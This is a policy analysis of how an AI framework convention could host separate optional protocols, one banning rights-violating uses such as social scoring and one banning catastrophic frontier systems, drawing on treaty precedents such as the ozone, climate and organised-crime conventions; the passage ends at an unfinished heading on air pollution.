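# A framework convention with optional protocols for AI prohibitions

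## Framework conventions, protocols and two kinds of AI prohibition

A framework convention is a treaty that sets shared aims, general duties and institutions for a field and leaves the detailed duties to later agreements, usually called protocols. States have used this method mainly for the environment, as in the treaties on the ozone layer and climate change. Since 2024, a few lawyers and policy researchers have proposed it for artificial intelligence.

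Proposals for international AI bans fall into two largely unrelated kinds. Some would prohibit practices that violate human rights, such as social scoring, where an authority rates people by their behaviour and treats them better or worse accordingly. Others would prohibit AI systems that could cause a catastrophe, such as systems that nobody can shut down. A single framework convention might cover both kinds, each in its own protocol, and let each state choose which protocols to join. Whether this would work depends on treaty law.

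### How a treaty comes to bind a state

A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, and consent to a large treaty normally takes two steps. A government first signs. The UN Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide*, a 1999 glossary, explains that this signature does not yet commit the state to the treaty's terms. It does oblige the state, in good faith, to avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. The state then consents to the treaty's duties by ratifying it. Between signing and ratifying, the government has time to win approval at home, often from a parliament, and to pass any laws the treaty requires. Some governments sign but never ratify. The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate agreement, but was never bound by its emission limits because it did not ratify. A state that missed the signing can still accede later, with the same legal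 effect as ratification.

A state that has ratified a treaty may not yet be bound by it. Most multilateral treaties take effect only after a set number of states have ratified them, and some also require that particular kinds of state be among those. This requirement is called the entry-into-force threshold. Once it is met, the treaty binds only the states that have ratified it, which are then its parties.

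A state can also ratify with a reservation, a declaration that certain provisions will not apply to it or will apply differently. A treaty may forbid reservations, and general treaty law rules out any that conflict with the treaty's object and purpose. Reservations are probably a poor way to let states choose which AI prohibitions to accept, because a reservation to a one-line ban comes close to refusing the ban. Separate protocols let states make the same choice openly.

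### The two-step process

No rule of international law defines a framework convention, and there is no fixed model for one, as Matz-Lück (2009) pointed out in *Framework Conventions as Regulatory Tools*. In these treaties, the convention sets out objectives, broad commitments and a general system of governance, while specific targets go into agreements that the parties negotiate alongside it or afterwards. Villalobos and Maas (2024) draw on her account in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* to argue for a framework convention on AI. Their definition centres on a two-step process in which states first conclude a treaty, generally open to all, that leaves its duties and mechanisms underspecified, and then specify both through protocols.

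Three treaties supply most of the experience that bears on the AI case.

- The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons restricts weapons that injure excessively or strike civilians and soldiers alike; states adopted it in 1980 and it entered into force in 1983. Its rules on particular weapons sit in five protocols: three from 1980, on undetectable fragments, on mines and booby traps and on incendiary weapons, one from 1995 on blinding lasers, and one from 2003 on explosive remnants of war.
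- The Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer dates from March 1985 and entered into force in September 1988. Its one protocol, the Montreal Protocol of 1987, limits the chemicals that destroy ozone.
- The United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) dates from May 1992 and entered into force in March 1994. The Kyoto Protocol, which states adopted in December 1997 and which entered into force in 2005, set emission limits for industrialised countries.

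None of the three pairs human-rights duties with the prevention of catastrophe, so each can test only part of the AI design.

A framework convention normally has clauses on aims, general duties and standing bodies, and the climate convention has all three. Its aim is to hold greenhouse gases in the atmosphere at a level that avoids dangerous interference with the climate. Its general duties are vague but binding. Gehring (2007), in *Treaty-making and treaty evolution*, lists some of them: governments must draw up inventories of their greenhouse gases, form national strategies and cooperate in research. Negotiators could not agree on a clause committing governments to stabilise carbon dioxide emissions. The convention's standing bodies are chiefly a secretariat, which does the administrative work, and a conference of the parties, which meets regularly to take decisions.

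According to Gehring, states bother with a treaty that asks so little because it changes the later bargaining. The first treaty settles in general terms what the problem is and who takes part in the talks, and it creates a continuing process. Reluctant governments then face the same demands at every meeting from other states and, increasingly, from groups at home, as well as any new scientific findings. The ozone case fits this account well. In 1985 the negotiators could not agree on any cut in the harmful chemicals, but two years later they adopted the Montreal Protocol, which required cuts.

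One successful case does not show that the method works in general, though. Gehring himself cites critics, including Lawrence Susskind, who in *Environmental Diplomacy* (1994) called the convention-and-protocol approach fundamentally flawed. Matz-Lück cautions that framework conventions and protocols are subject to the same law as any other treaties, and so are not in themselves easier to negotiate or more flexible. The two steps are also not always distinct. Villalobos and Maas describe hybrids, in which the convention regulates in detail whatever the parties already agree on and leaves only the contested parts for later. The 1989 Basel Convention on hazardous waste, for example, laid down detailed rules on transport but left a later protocol to settle who pays for damage.

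### Protocols, annexes, amendments and separate treaties

A protocol is a separate treaty with its own text, duties and parties. An annex is part of the treaty it belongs to, and a state that ratifies the treaty usually accepts the annexes too. Drafters put technical lists in annexes, such as the protected species in the convention on trade in endangered species, because these lists need frequent changes. Under the usual procedure, which Gehring describes, the conference of the parties adopts a change to the annex by majority, and the change binds every party that does not object within a set period, often 90 days. A party that does nothing is therefore bound by a changed annex but not by a new protocol.

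An amendment changes the treaty itself. It normally requires a new round of ratification and binds only the parties that ratify it, so two parties to the same treaty can have different duties. The Montreal Protocol also has a rarer device, the adjustment, which tightens existing limits for all parties without new ratification, even for those that voted against it. In 2007 Gehring knew of no treaty system that had copied this device.

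Because a free-standing treaty has no parent convention, its negotiators need not settle the general aims of a whole field first, and they can admit any state they like. But they have to set up their own meetings, secretariat and budget, or rely on an existing organisation for them.

What matters is whether a state must consent to an instrument separately, and the instrument's name is an unreliable guide to that. According to the UN Treaty Collection, a treaty's title normally has no overriding legal effect, and its list of instruments called "protocol" includes some whose only purpose is to amend older treaties. Conversely, the convention on pollution from ships has some voluntary annexes that work much like optional protocols.

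### Two senses of "protocol"

Even protocols that need separate ratification serve two different purposes. Some, like the Montreal Protocol, supply duties that their convention left open. Without that protocol, the Vienna Convention would not oblige anyone to cut production of any chemical. The optional protocols to human-rights treaties instead add duties or procedures for states willing to go further. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights of 1966 already contains a full list of duties, from the ban on torture to the right to a fair trial, which would apply without its two optional protocols. The Department of Justice Canada explains that an optional protocol may add a procedure or a subject. The covenant's first adds a procedure that lets individuals complain to a committee of experts, and its second adds a subject, the abolition of the death penalty. The UN Treaty Collection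 calls the result a "two-tier system", and SPREP (2025), the environment programme of the Pacific island states, still uses the same wording.

The difference follows from how the two fields make law. Gehring says environmental treaties start with targets that states can realistically meet and tighten them as knowledge grows. Human-rights conventions set out a comprehensive catalogue of rights at once, which he thinks creates "enormous implementation deficits". His description of drafting habits seems fair, but the criticism is a passing remark by a specialist in environmental law, and a human-rights lawyer might answer that a right is worth declaring before every state respects it.

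Both kinds of protocol are optional, in that parties to the convention can choose whether to join. Most are open only to those parties. Under Article 16 of the Vienna Convention, as published by the UN Environment Programme, a state can join a protocol only if it is already a party to the convention or becomes one at the same time. This rule is practical because a protocol can be kept short by relying on the convention's aims, bodies and decision procedures, and an outsider would be using these without having agreed to them or helped to pay for them. The case for the rule is stronger when a protocol sets up a complaints procedure, since nobody can complain that a state broke a covenant it never joined.

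Some protocols, however, are open to states that never joined the parent convention. The 1967 Protocol on refugees can admit such states, including the United States, because it incorporates the main articles of the 1951 Refugee Convention by reference and binds its parties to apply them. The usual rule, that only parties to a convention may join its protocols, is awkward for AI because a state that wants only the ban on catastrophic systems must also accept the convention's general duties, including any on human rights.

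### Two kinds of AI prohibition

Many of the bans under discussion appear together in the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which two civil-society organisations, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. More than 300 prominent figures have signed it. The Call asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines, meaning specific prohibitions on things too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. The 2026 version of its FAQ gives ten examples, but the organisers endorse none in particular and leave the exact definitions to talks between scientists and diplomats.

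The Call divides its examples into *uses*, meaning what people may do with AI, and *behaviours*, meaning what the systems themselves can do. That is a different division from the one between human rights and catastrophe. Sorted by the harm each would mainly prevent, the ten come out roughly like this:

| Example | Heading in the Call | Main harm |
|---|---|---|
| Social scoring and mass surveillance | Use | Rights violation |
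| AI systems that pass as human without disclosure | Use | Rights violation |
| Sexual abuse material and hidden manipulation of children | Use | Rights violation |
| AI control over nuclear launch decisions | Use | Catastrophe |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | Use | Both |
| Superhuman persuasion of large populations | Use | Both |
| Uncontrolled release of AI agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure | Behaviour | Catastrophe |
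| Help with weapons of mass destruction | Behaviour | Catastrophe |
| Self-replication or self-improvement without human authorisation | Behaviour | Catastrophe |
| Systems that people cannot terminate after losing control of them | Behaviour | Catastrophe |

Here, "rights protocol" means a protocol that bans AI uses in the first group, and "frontier-risk protocol" means one that bans developing or using AI systems that could cause catastrophe. Neither term is official.

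The rights prohibitions have the longer legal history. UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which all 193 member states adopted in 2021, rejects social scoring and mass surveillance. Tech Policy Press' *The AI Red Line Challenge* traces this to a demand by Michelle Bachelet, then the UN's human-rights chief, for a ban on AI systems that fail to comply with human-rights law. The Recommendation is not a treaty, however, and no state has ratified it. Global Partners Digital (2026), a human-rights organisation, argues that binding law already covers much of this, because existing treaties protect privacy, expression and equality and require states to restrict practices that cannot be shown to be lawful, necessary and proportionate. If that is right, a rights protocol would resemble a human-rights optional protocol, adding a more precise rule to duties that most states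 already have.

The typical frontier-risk ban has no comparable basis. The World Economic Forum (2025) gives similar examples (unauthorised self-replication, breaking into computer systems, enabling weapons of mass destruction) and presents them as a starting point for defining unacceptable behaviour. Treaties on biological and chemical weapons cover part of the field, but no treaty sets how capable a system must be before its development becomes unlawful. Any such limit would need revision as the systems change. Setting and revising it looks much more like the work of an environmental protocol.

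The two kinds also differ in what a state gains by complying alone. A government that gives up social scoring protects its own residents whatever its neighbours do, but one that stops building self-replicating systems gains far less if a rival continues, since such a system could spread across borders. Most duties in a frontier-risk protocol would therefore be interdependent, worth keeping only if certain other states keep them too. This is in slight tension with Villalobos and Maas, who class framework conventions among the treaties whose duties hold regardless of what other parties do. However, their classification concerns the parent treaty and does not obviously rule out a protocol whose duties depend on who else has joined.

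Some examples fit more than one group. The Call would prohibit weapons that kill people without meaningful human control and clear human accountability. One objection to such weapons is that a machine takes a life and nobody answers for it, which concerns the right to life. Another is that large numbers of them might start or escalate a war faster than any commander could intervene. The same ban would address both objections, but the first calls for rules on every use and the second for limits on numbers and on links to command systems. States have also discussed these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2014, so that convention is a third possible place for the ban. Mass persuasion also fits more than one group, since the Call's example covers both manipulated elections and threats to social stability.

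Some signs suggest that the two kinds of prohibition do not attract equal attention. The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* report that six concerns came up in all their workshops: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive cyber capabilities; lethal autonomous weapons; mass manipulation; and children's safety. Mass surveillance and social scoring, which 193 states had already rejected on paper, are not among them. Workshops run by a campaign are weak evidence of what governments would sign. Still, supporters of a rights protocol have some reason to want a shared convention, and supporters of a frontier-risk protocol have some reason to ask what they would gain from sharing one.

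The question is whether states could place a rights protocol and a frontier-risk protocol under one framework convention, and whether this would achieve more than two free-standing treaties. Each protocol would be ratified separately and have its own entry-into-force threshold and verification.

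## What an AI convention and its protocols would contain

Villalobos and Maas (2024) observed that most proposals for an AI treaty include little about its design. One exception is *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), from the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. It outlines a convention with nine possible protocols and develops one of them, on catastrophic risks, in some detail.

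### The CIGI proposal

The convention would have three aims, and each protocol would serve one of them:

- To share the benefits of AI: protocols on access to safe AI tools and skills, on using AI for global public goods such as vaccines, and on dividing the gains from higher productivity.
- To reduce global risks: protocols on public safety, on concentrations of power, on super-persuasion and freedom of thought, and on military use.
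- To make legitimate decisions about the future of AI: protocols on how humanity decides about later systems, and on worldwide reflection about AI that matches people at most mental tasks or that might be sentient.

Cass-Beggs and colleagues offer these topics as illustrations. They accept that existing treaties may already cover some of them and that others may belong in separate instruments.

The convention itself would do little more than state an objective and some principles, create a conference of the parties, and provide ways to review progress and settle disputes. States could leave the creation of other bodies to the protocols so that they can agree on the convention quickly. One principle is that joint action must be strong enough to achieve its aims but should intrude on state sovereignty as little as possible.

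Few topics on the list resemble the rights prohibitions in the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. The protocol on super-persuasion is the closest, because it would protect freedom of thought, and a protocol on concentrations of power might limit how a government or company could use AI against people. None of the nine topics covers social scoring, mass surveillance, AI-made sexual abuse material or AI systems that pass as human.

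Cass-Beggs and colleagues include "hyper-surveillance" in their chart of AI risks and report that at least 75 countries already use AI surveillance tools. They probably left it off their list of protocols because they looked for problems that cross borders and that no government can solve alone. A government that spies on its own residents can stop without anyone's help. A convention that used only this test would have no obvious place for a rights protocol. To include one, it would have to add a second ground for action to its aims, namely that some practices are wrong wherever they happen.

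Banning dangerous AI and protecting rights are linked in practice, however. Cass-Beggs and colleagues warn that some defences against AI weapons, such as mass surveillance, could themselves become global risks. A government might monitor everyone's computer use to enforce a ban on dangerous AI. A rights protocol could limit that monitoring, but only if the government had joined both protocols.

### A ban that depends on assessed risk

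The CIGI protocol on public safety, a frontier-risk protocol, would give its parties three main duties. They would not allow anyone under their effective control to develop or use an AI system that poses an unacceptable risk to global public safety, unless the international community had authorised it. They would enforce common standards for AI developers and for companies that supply computing power. They would also cooperate with verification, including the monitoring of AI facilities.

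How strictly the protocol treated a system would depend on its assessed risk:

| Tier | Risk to global public safety | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| One | Negligible | No common restrictions; each state regulates as it likes |
| Two | Manageable | Developers and users need a licence that meets common standards |
| Three | Tolerable | Only an international joint laboratory may develop and run the system |
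| Four | Unacceptable | Nobody may develop the system until better safeguards lower the risk |

Tier four would set a limit on risk rather than list forbidden systems. Governments would decide how much risk to accept, and scientists would estimate how much a given system carried. Cass-Beggs and colleagues compare this with nuclear power, where the chance of severe damage to a reactor core must typically stay below one in 10,000 a year, but they propose no such figure for AI. They would have regulators use the most cautious reasonable estimate when scientists disagree, partly to give developers a reason to improve the science.

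The same text could therefore ban almost nothing or a great deal. If AI advances slowly and researchers learn to control it, few systems would go to the joint laboratory and none would be off limits. If AI advances quickly and nobody finds a reliable method of control, many of the most advanced systems would go to the laboratory, and even the laboratory would not train the most powerful ones. This flexibility suits a fast-moving technology, but a parliament ratifying the four tiers would know less about what will become illegal than one ratifying a ban on social scoring. It would be accepting limits that others will set later, using methods that Cass-Beggs and colleagues themselves describe as being in their infancy, including tests for dangerous capabilities and rough proxies such as the amount of computing power used in training.

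Five bodies would run the system: a council of governments to set the risk thresholds and decide on sanctions, a scientific commission to assess AI systems, an agency to write standards and monitor compliance, the joint laboratory, and an adjudicator for disputes. Cass-Beggs and colleagues suggest that these bodies could also serve other protocols. That seems plausible for the adjudicator, and perhaps for the council. The commission would have less to offer a rights protocol, because an estimate of catastrophic risk doesn't help decide whether a city's scheme for rating its residents amounts to social scoring. That decision needs lawyers who know the facts of the scheme.

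Cass-Beggs and colleagues give three reasons for negotiating this protocol early. A catastrophe could kill millions or even billions of people, it might become possible within a few years or less, and all societies have an interest in avoiding it, which may make agreement easier than on other AI issues. The third reason is the weakest. They acknowledge that states have strong incentives to break joint commitments to gain an advantage. Tier three would also require the countries with the leading developers, chiefly the United States and China, to hand over their most advanced work to a shared laboratory. Giving up social scoring would be a much smaller sacrifice for either country. If protocols were ordered by ease of agreement, a rights protocol might well come first.

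The first two reasons support starting early on the safety protocol. Cass-Beggs and colleagues add that it need not take precedence over the others, since governments can negotiate several agreements in parallel. They would let a core group of states adopt it first but want it to apply to every country eventually, so that nobody can build systems that endanger others.

### Putting some bans in the convention

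Villalobos and Maas would put more into the convention itself. They fear that a vague parent treaty would create an illusion of regulation, and that some states would ratify it and then refuse to join the protocols that give it substance. They recommend a hybrid, like the Basel Convention, with precise duties where states already agree and general duties elsewhere.

The convention's contents would depend on what states already agree on. Villalobos and Maas cite two UN General Assembly resolutions from 2024, which support AI that is safe, respects human rights and benefits everyone. They also see growing support among governments and experts for making certain types or uses of AI illegal. On that basis, they suggest that the convention could ban highly advanced systems that can plan far ahead, that may be misaligned (pursue goals their makers did not intend), or that people could misuse very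 easily and widely.

General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding, so a government's vote for one is a poor guide to what it would ratify. The bans are also worded very broadly. Read literally, a ban on advanced systems that plan far ahead might cover many of the AI agents that companies now sell, and no government has voted to ban those.

The hybrid would also weaken the case for separate protocols. A ban in the convention binds every party, so a state that wanted only the rights protocol would also have to accept the convention's frontier-risk bans. The precise duties in a shared convention should probably be ones that supporters of either protocol could accept, such as reporting serious AI incidents to the other parties.

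Other recommendations by Villalobos and Maas fit the shared design better. One is that the convention should list protocols that its parties must negotiate, perhaps by set dates. They have good reason to worry about delay. The Kyoto Protocol entered into force eleven years after the climate convention, and the Paris Agreement twenty-two years after it. Two protocols to the Convention on Biological Diversity took ten and twenty-one years. The Montreal Protocol is the exception, having entered into force within four months of the Vienna Convention.

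An AI convention could list both a rights protocol and a frontier-risk protocol for later negotiation, so that supporters of each would have a promise that theirs would be negotiated. That promise would be worth something, but a duty to negotiate does not guarantee a treaty. Since 1970, the Non-Proliferation Treaty has required its parties to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament, and the nuclear powers still have their weapons.

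They also want verification to start at once, through an existing or new institution, because AI is advancing too fast to wait for a protocol. If states will not accept a full system, the convention could set up a basic one for the conference of the parties to develop. Before any protocol exists, the basic system could collect reports and train inspectors, but there may be little to verify because inspectors need a specific rule to check against.

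The last recommendation is to give states economic reasons to comply. Access to other states' markets could depend on meeting international standards for managing AI risks, and access to some benefits of AI could depend on compliance, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty offers help with civil nuclear power to states that give up nuclear weapons. With optional protocols, the drafters would have to decide whether states earn these rewards by joining the convention or by joining a protocol. If joining the convention were enough, a state could collect the rewards without joining any protocol. It makes more sense to attach them to the protocol that imposes the demanding duties.

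### The Council of Europe convention

One framework convention on AI already exists. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature on 5 September 2024. The convention needs only five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members.

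Article 16 comes closest to a prohibition. It requires each party to assess whether it needs a moratorium, a ban or some other measure against uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Each party makes this judgement for itself, so two parties could assess the same social scoring system, reach opposite conclusions and both comply. A rights protocol would replace the duty to consider a ban with a ban that is the same for all parties to the protocol.

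The convention's duties apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. Each state must declare whether it will apply the same duties to other companies or take other suitable measures. States need not apply the convention to activities that protect national security. The convention excludes national defence and most research and development on systems that are not yet available for use. Villalobos and Maas criticise these exceptions for leaving significant gaps, and add that the remaining duties mostly repeat established international rules.

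Nothing in this convention's text seems to rule out a frontier-risk protocol. The convention has no article on how to adopt protocols, but it allows the conference of the parties to consider supplementing it. The Council of Europe's 2001 convention on cybercrime has a similar clause and now has two protocols. A protocol is a separate treaty, so its drafters could give it a wider scope than the convention it supplements.

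A frontier-risk protocol would have to cover much more than the convention does. The firms that build the most advanced AI are mostly private, the riskiest step may be development, and armed forces are among the likely users. The convention either exempts these areas or leaves much of the choice about them to each state. The protocol would therefore need its own rules for all of them, as well as an inspection system, and would share little with the convention except a secretariat and a meeting schedule.

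Membership is a harder problem. Cass-Beggs and colleagues describe the convention as open to all countries, while Villalobos and Maas call it closed. Both are partly right, because a state that did not take part in the negotiations can ask to join but needs the unanimous consent of the existing parties. Villalobos and Maas expect many states not to join a convention they had little part in writing. Their example is the cybercrime convention, which Brazil did not join until 2022 and India still had not joined when they wrote.

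China took no part in negotiating the AI convention, and a ban on dangerous frontier systems would be of little value to other states unless China joined. The drafters could open a protocol containing such a ban to states outside the convention, as the drafters of the 1967 refugee protocol did. But the protocol would then need aims and institutions that did not depend on the convention, so it would in effect be a separate treaty.

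A rights protocol would fit much better in the Council of Europe. Its subject matches the convention's purpose, Article 16 already points towards bans, and the protocol would be worth having even if only some states joined.

### Proposals at the United Nations

A UN convention would be open to every state from the start. The UN has created a scientific panel and an annual meeting on AI, but neither negotiates treaties. The General Assembly established the annual meeting in August 2025, and *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) describes it as a non-negotiating format where governments, companies and others exchange views.

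Camelli and de Mooij work at New York University's Center on International Cooperation. They want the Dialogue to produce a Global AI Governance Roadmap, a single document with six annexes under three headings:

- Managing risks: a common framework for testing frontier AI models, and a declaration on elections and public information.
- Distributing rewards: a framework for sharing computing power, data and skills, and guidelines for the use of AI by governments.
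- Aligning rules: a mechanism to make national regulations compatible, and a paper on how the existing institutions could fit together.

The work would take 24 months. The first six months would be spent on consultations and agreeing on the annexes, the next twelve on expert meetings and drafting, and the last six on negotiating a text for the General Assembly.

Camelli and de Mooij propose no treaty bans on either kind of AI. Their testing annex, with its shared risk categories and disclosure thresholds, is the closest to a frontier-risk protocol. To protect rights, their guidelines for governments would set minimum standards for transparency, independent audits and human oversight. These might expose an abusive social-scoring scheme without making it illegal. In the annex on public information, they call for "enforceable expectations" of online platforms, but they place these in a declaration,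 which normally has no legal force of its own.

The roadmap's six annexes also differ from optional protocols in that governments would settle them together as one package, while each state could choose which protocols to join. A package might suit matters that need a common approach, such as model testing and documentation, and a framework convention could take over much of that work. A package is less suited to contested bans, because a major power that rejected one annex could hold up the other five.

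The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, made his own proposal at a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November 2026. The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) has the central sentence of his speech. In it he gave states a year to draw up a "globally inclusive and principles-based" framework for managing AI risks, with independent and credible oversight. Speaking to reporters at the close of the summit, he put it more modestly. According to the UN News Service report in allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), he asked states to "begin discussions" on such a framework. He named six components:

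- shared safety measures;
- common approaches to testing;
- safeguards and standards;
- basic transparency requirements;
- independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models;
- support for countries that need help to put these into practice.

This framework would not be a framework convention, despite its name. Three days before the summit, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said "it's not a treaty, it's not regulation". Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that he described it as something countries could use to build their own safety systems. The summit's organisers planned no negotiated outcome and kept military uses off the agenda.

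Prohibitions are also missing from the six components. IISD, a sustainable-development institute, reported that Guterres had listed red lines among his four priorities when he addressed the first Global Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026. In Bridgetown he repeated his support for a ban on autonomous weapons but did not include the ban in the proposed framework. He may have judged that talks would start more easily without bans. His term ends in December 2026, so he will not see the talks through.

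The summit still gave some idea of what governments might want from a frontier-risk protocol. Gill pointed to a call by Norway and Finland to control frontier AI models, which 32 states and the European Commission had signed. That is significant support, though far short of the 193 states behind UNESCO's recommendation against social scoring and mass surveillance. In a video message, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, argued that access to markets should depend on agreeing to the principles of his Paris Call for AI Security. Villalobos and Maas recommend a similar incentive.

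Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados and co-host of the summit, agreed that a government should be able to cut off access to a foreign company's AI models in an emergency, and that the company should pay if one of its AI agents hacked a bank in her country. allAfrica quotes her as saying that the power to switch off a model "has to be a condition of the sale". Most states have no frontier developer to restrain, so a protocol that only restricted developers would require little of them and give them no new powers. Rights like these would give them a reason to join.

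### Where each element would go

These proposals suggest that the convention should contain the provisions that both protocols need in the same form and that a state could accept without accepting either ban. Everything else should go in the protocol that needs it.

The convention would define "AI system" for both protocols, since otherwise each could end up regulating different things under the same name. Guterres similarly asked for common terminology and comparable assessments in Bridgetown, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). "Social scoring" matters only to the rights protocol, which would define it, and the definition should stay fairly stable so that officials and courts can apply it. The thresholds for dangerous systems will need frequent revision, so they would fit best in an annex to the frontier-risk protocol.

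The protocols could share some scientific advice. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI already gathers evidence on both benefits and risks, and a convention could rely on its general reports. Deciding which tier a particular model belongs in would require a standing technical staff with access to confidential information, and only the frontier-risk protocol would need such a staff.

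Penalties are the hardest element for the protocols to share. Human-rights treaties usually rely on published findings by expert committees, which embarrass governments but have few other consequences for them. A state that gave up developing a valuable AI system would want more assurance that its rivals had done the same. For this reason, Cass-Beggs and colleagues would give their council power over sanctions. If the convention applied those sanctions to every protocol, some governments might refuse the rights protocol for fear that a dispute over police cameras could cut off their access to computer chips.

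One possible division looks like this:

| Element | Convention | Rights protocol | Frontier-risk protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions | Common terms such as "AI system" and "developer" | The banned practices, such as social scoring, in fixed wording | Risk tiers and thresholds, in an annex open to revision |
| Scientific advice | General reports from a shared panel | Reports on how the banned practices affect people | A technical commission that assesses particular systems |
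| Secretariat | One secretariat for the convention and all protocols | Support for a committee of human-rights experts | Support for a council and an inspection agency |
| Bans | None, or only those that nearly every state accepts | Social scoring, mass surveillance and similar uses | Systems whose risk is unacceptable, until safeguards improve |
| Inspections | Regular national reports, including on serious incidents | Review of national reports, perhaps with individual complaints | Monitoring of AI developers and large computing facilities |
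| Penalties | A procedure for settling disputes | Published findings, and remedies in national courts | Loss of market access or AI benefits; other sanctions by the council |

A state with no large AI developers might join only the convention and the rights protocol. It would pay a share of the common secretariat's costs, report serious incidents, end any social scoring and answer to the expert committee. Inspectors would not visit its data centres, and it would face no sanctions over frontier AI.

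A government that wanted only the frontier-risk protocol might find the convention's human-rights duties easier to accept if the drafters took the wording of those duties from the General Assembly's March 2024 resolution, which member states adopted unanimously. Few governments could then object to the content, though some might object to being bound by it.

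## How different the protocols of one convention can be

This division of the elements works only if two very different protocols can share a convention. No rule of treaty law limits how much protocols may differ, so the best test is what states have done. The weapons, ozone and climate conventions have rather uniform protocols. The protocols to the conventions on organised crime and air pollution vary more, which makes them closer to the AI case.

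### Four kinds of difference

Protocols can differ in:

- the thing they regulate, such as land mines or laser weapons;
- the reason for regulating it, such as protecting people's rights or preventing a disaster;
- who must change their behaviour, such as soldiers, factory owners or the police;
- which experts governments need to write the rules and check compliance.

Some of these differences cause more trouble than others. If protocols differ only in what they prohibit, drafters can write a new definition and keep nearly everything else. A different reason for the prohibition is harder to accommodate, because the convention's aims have to cover it. When the duties fall on different people, different ministries usually send the negotiators. When the protocols need different experts, they can't share technical bodies, which removes one of the main savings from having a convention.

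The table compares the three main precedents with the AI proposal.

| Protocols | Thing regulated | Reason | Who must change | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five weapons protocols | Different weapons | The same: limiting suffering in war | Armed forces | Mostly the same: military lawyers and weapons engineers |
| Montreal Protocol on ozone | Related chemicals | At first one, later two | Makers and users of the chemicals | The same: atmospheric scientists and industrial chemists |
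| Kyoto Protocol and Paris Agreement on climate | The same gases | The same: limiting climate change | Similar industries, but in different groups of states | The same: climate scientists and energy economists |
| Rights and frontier-risk protocols on AI | Overlapping: uses of AI, and AI systems themselves | Different: rights, and preventing catastrophe | Mostly different: public authorities, and AI developers | Mostly different: human-rights lawyers, and computer scientists |

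The weapons convention is less varied than it looks. Its five protocols cover weapons as different as blinding lasers and land mines, but they all apply the law of armed conflict, so the same military lawyers can negotiate all of them.

The Montreal Protocol has grown over time. It controls methyl bromide, which farmers use to fumigate soil, as well as the gases in refrigerators. In 2016 the parties agreed in the Kigali Amendment to also phase down a group of refrigerants that barely affect the ozone layer but strongly warm the climate. Chemical companies had introduced many of these as substitutes for gases the protocol had already banned. The amendment gave the protocol a second purpose, limiting climate change, which was fairly easy to add because the industry and the experts stayed the same. An AI convention would have to handle changes in purpose, industry and experts all at once.

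### Human trafficking, migrant smuggling and firearms

The UN Convention against Transnational Organized Crime is the closest precedent. Under Article 1 of the text that the United Nations (2000) adopted, its purpose is to promote cooperation against organised crime that crosses borders. It has three protocols:

- The trafficking protocol covers people who recruit or move others by force, deception or abuse of power in order to exploit them. It also deals with help for the victims.
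- The smuggling protocol covers people who help migrants enter a country illegally for profit.
- The firearms protocol covers the illegal manufacture of and trade in guns. It requires governments to see that manufacturers mark each gun, and to license exports.

These protocols regulate different things for partly different reasons. The trafficking protocol protects people from exploitation and names respect for victims' human rights among its purposes. The firearms protocol is mainly about public safety. So the convention already combines something close to a rights protocol with something close to a security protocol. The protocols differ less in the people and expertise they need. All three rely on police and prosecutors, though the trafficking protocol also needs specialists in victim support and the firearms protocol needs people who can trace a gun by its markings.

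Article 37 governs the link between the convention and its protocols. It has four rules:

1. Protocols may supplement the convention.
2. Only a party to the convention may join a protocol.
3. A party to the convention is not bound by a protocol unless it joins that protocol.
4. Anyone interpreting a protocol must read it together with the convention, taking the protocol's own purpose into account.

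The last rule matters most when protocols exist for different reasons. A court applying the trafficking protocol can give weight to protecting victims, even though the convention's stated purpose is only cooperation against crime. An AI convention could use the same rule so that nobody reads a ban on social scoring as only a safety measure.

States have made use of the freedom to choose. UNODC (2024), the UN's office on drugs and crime, gives these numbers of parties:

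| Treaty | In force since | Parties in 2024 | Share of the convention's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convention | 2003 | 192 | 100% |
| Trafficking protocol | 2003 | 182 | 95% |
| Smuggling protocol | 2004 | 152 | 79% |
| Firearms protocol | 2005 | 123 | 64% |

The convention and each of its protocols needed forty ratifications to enter into force, according to the United Nations, so a higher threshold does not explain why the firearms protocol was slower. It opened for signature later than the others, but it still has by far the fewest parties. States also choose different protocols. The United States has joined the trafficking and smuggling protocols but not the one on firearms, while China has joined those on trafficking and firearms but not the one on smuggling. These gaps have not kept states from joining the convention itself, which had 194 parties by August 2025, according to the NUS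 Centre for International Law in Singapore.

The convention's procedures link its protocols. LegaCarta's *United Nations Convention against Transnational Organized Crime*, a summary in a treaty database, lists extradition, mutual legal assistance (in which one country collects evidence for another's case), police cooperation, technical help and training. Each protocol extends the convention's provisions to its own crimes, with any necessary changes.

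Suppose an Italian prosecutor wants to try a human trafficker who has fled to Brazil. The trafficking protocol defines the crime. The convention can provide the legal basis for asking Brazil to hand the suspect over, and it has procedures for obtaining bank records and seizing the profits. If the suspect had dealt in illegal guns instead, the prosecutor could use the same procedures, provided both countries had joined the firearms protocol. Because the convention contains these provisions, the trafficking protocol needs only twenty articles.

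### Eight protocols on air pollution

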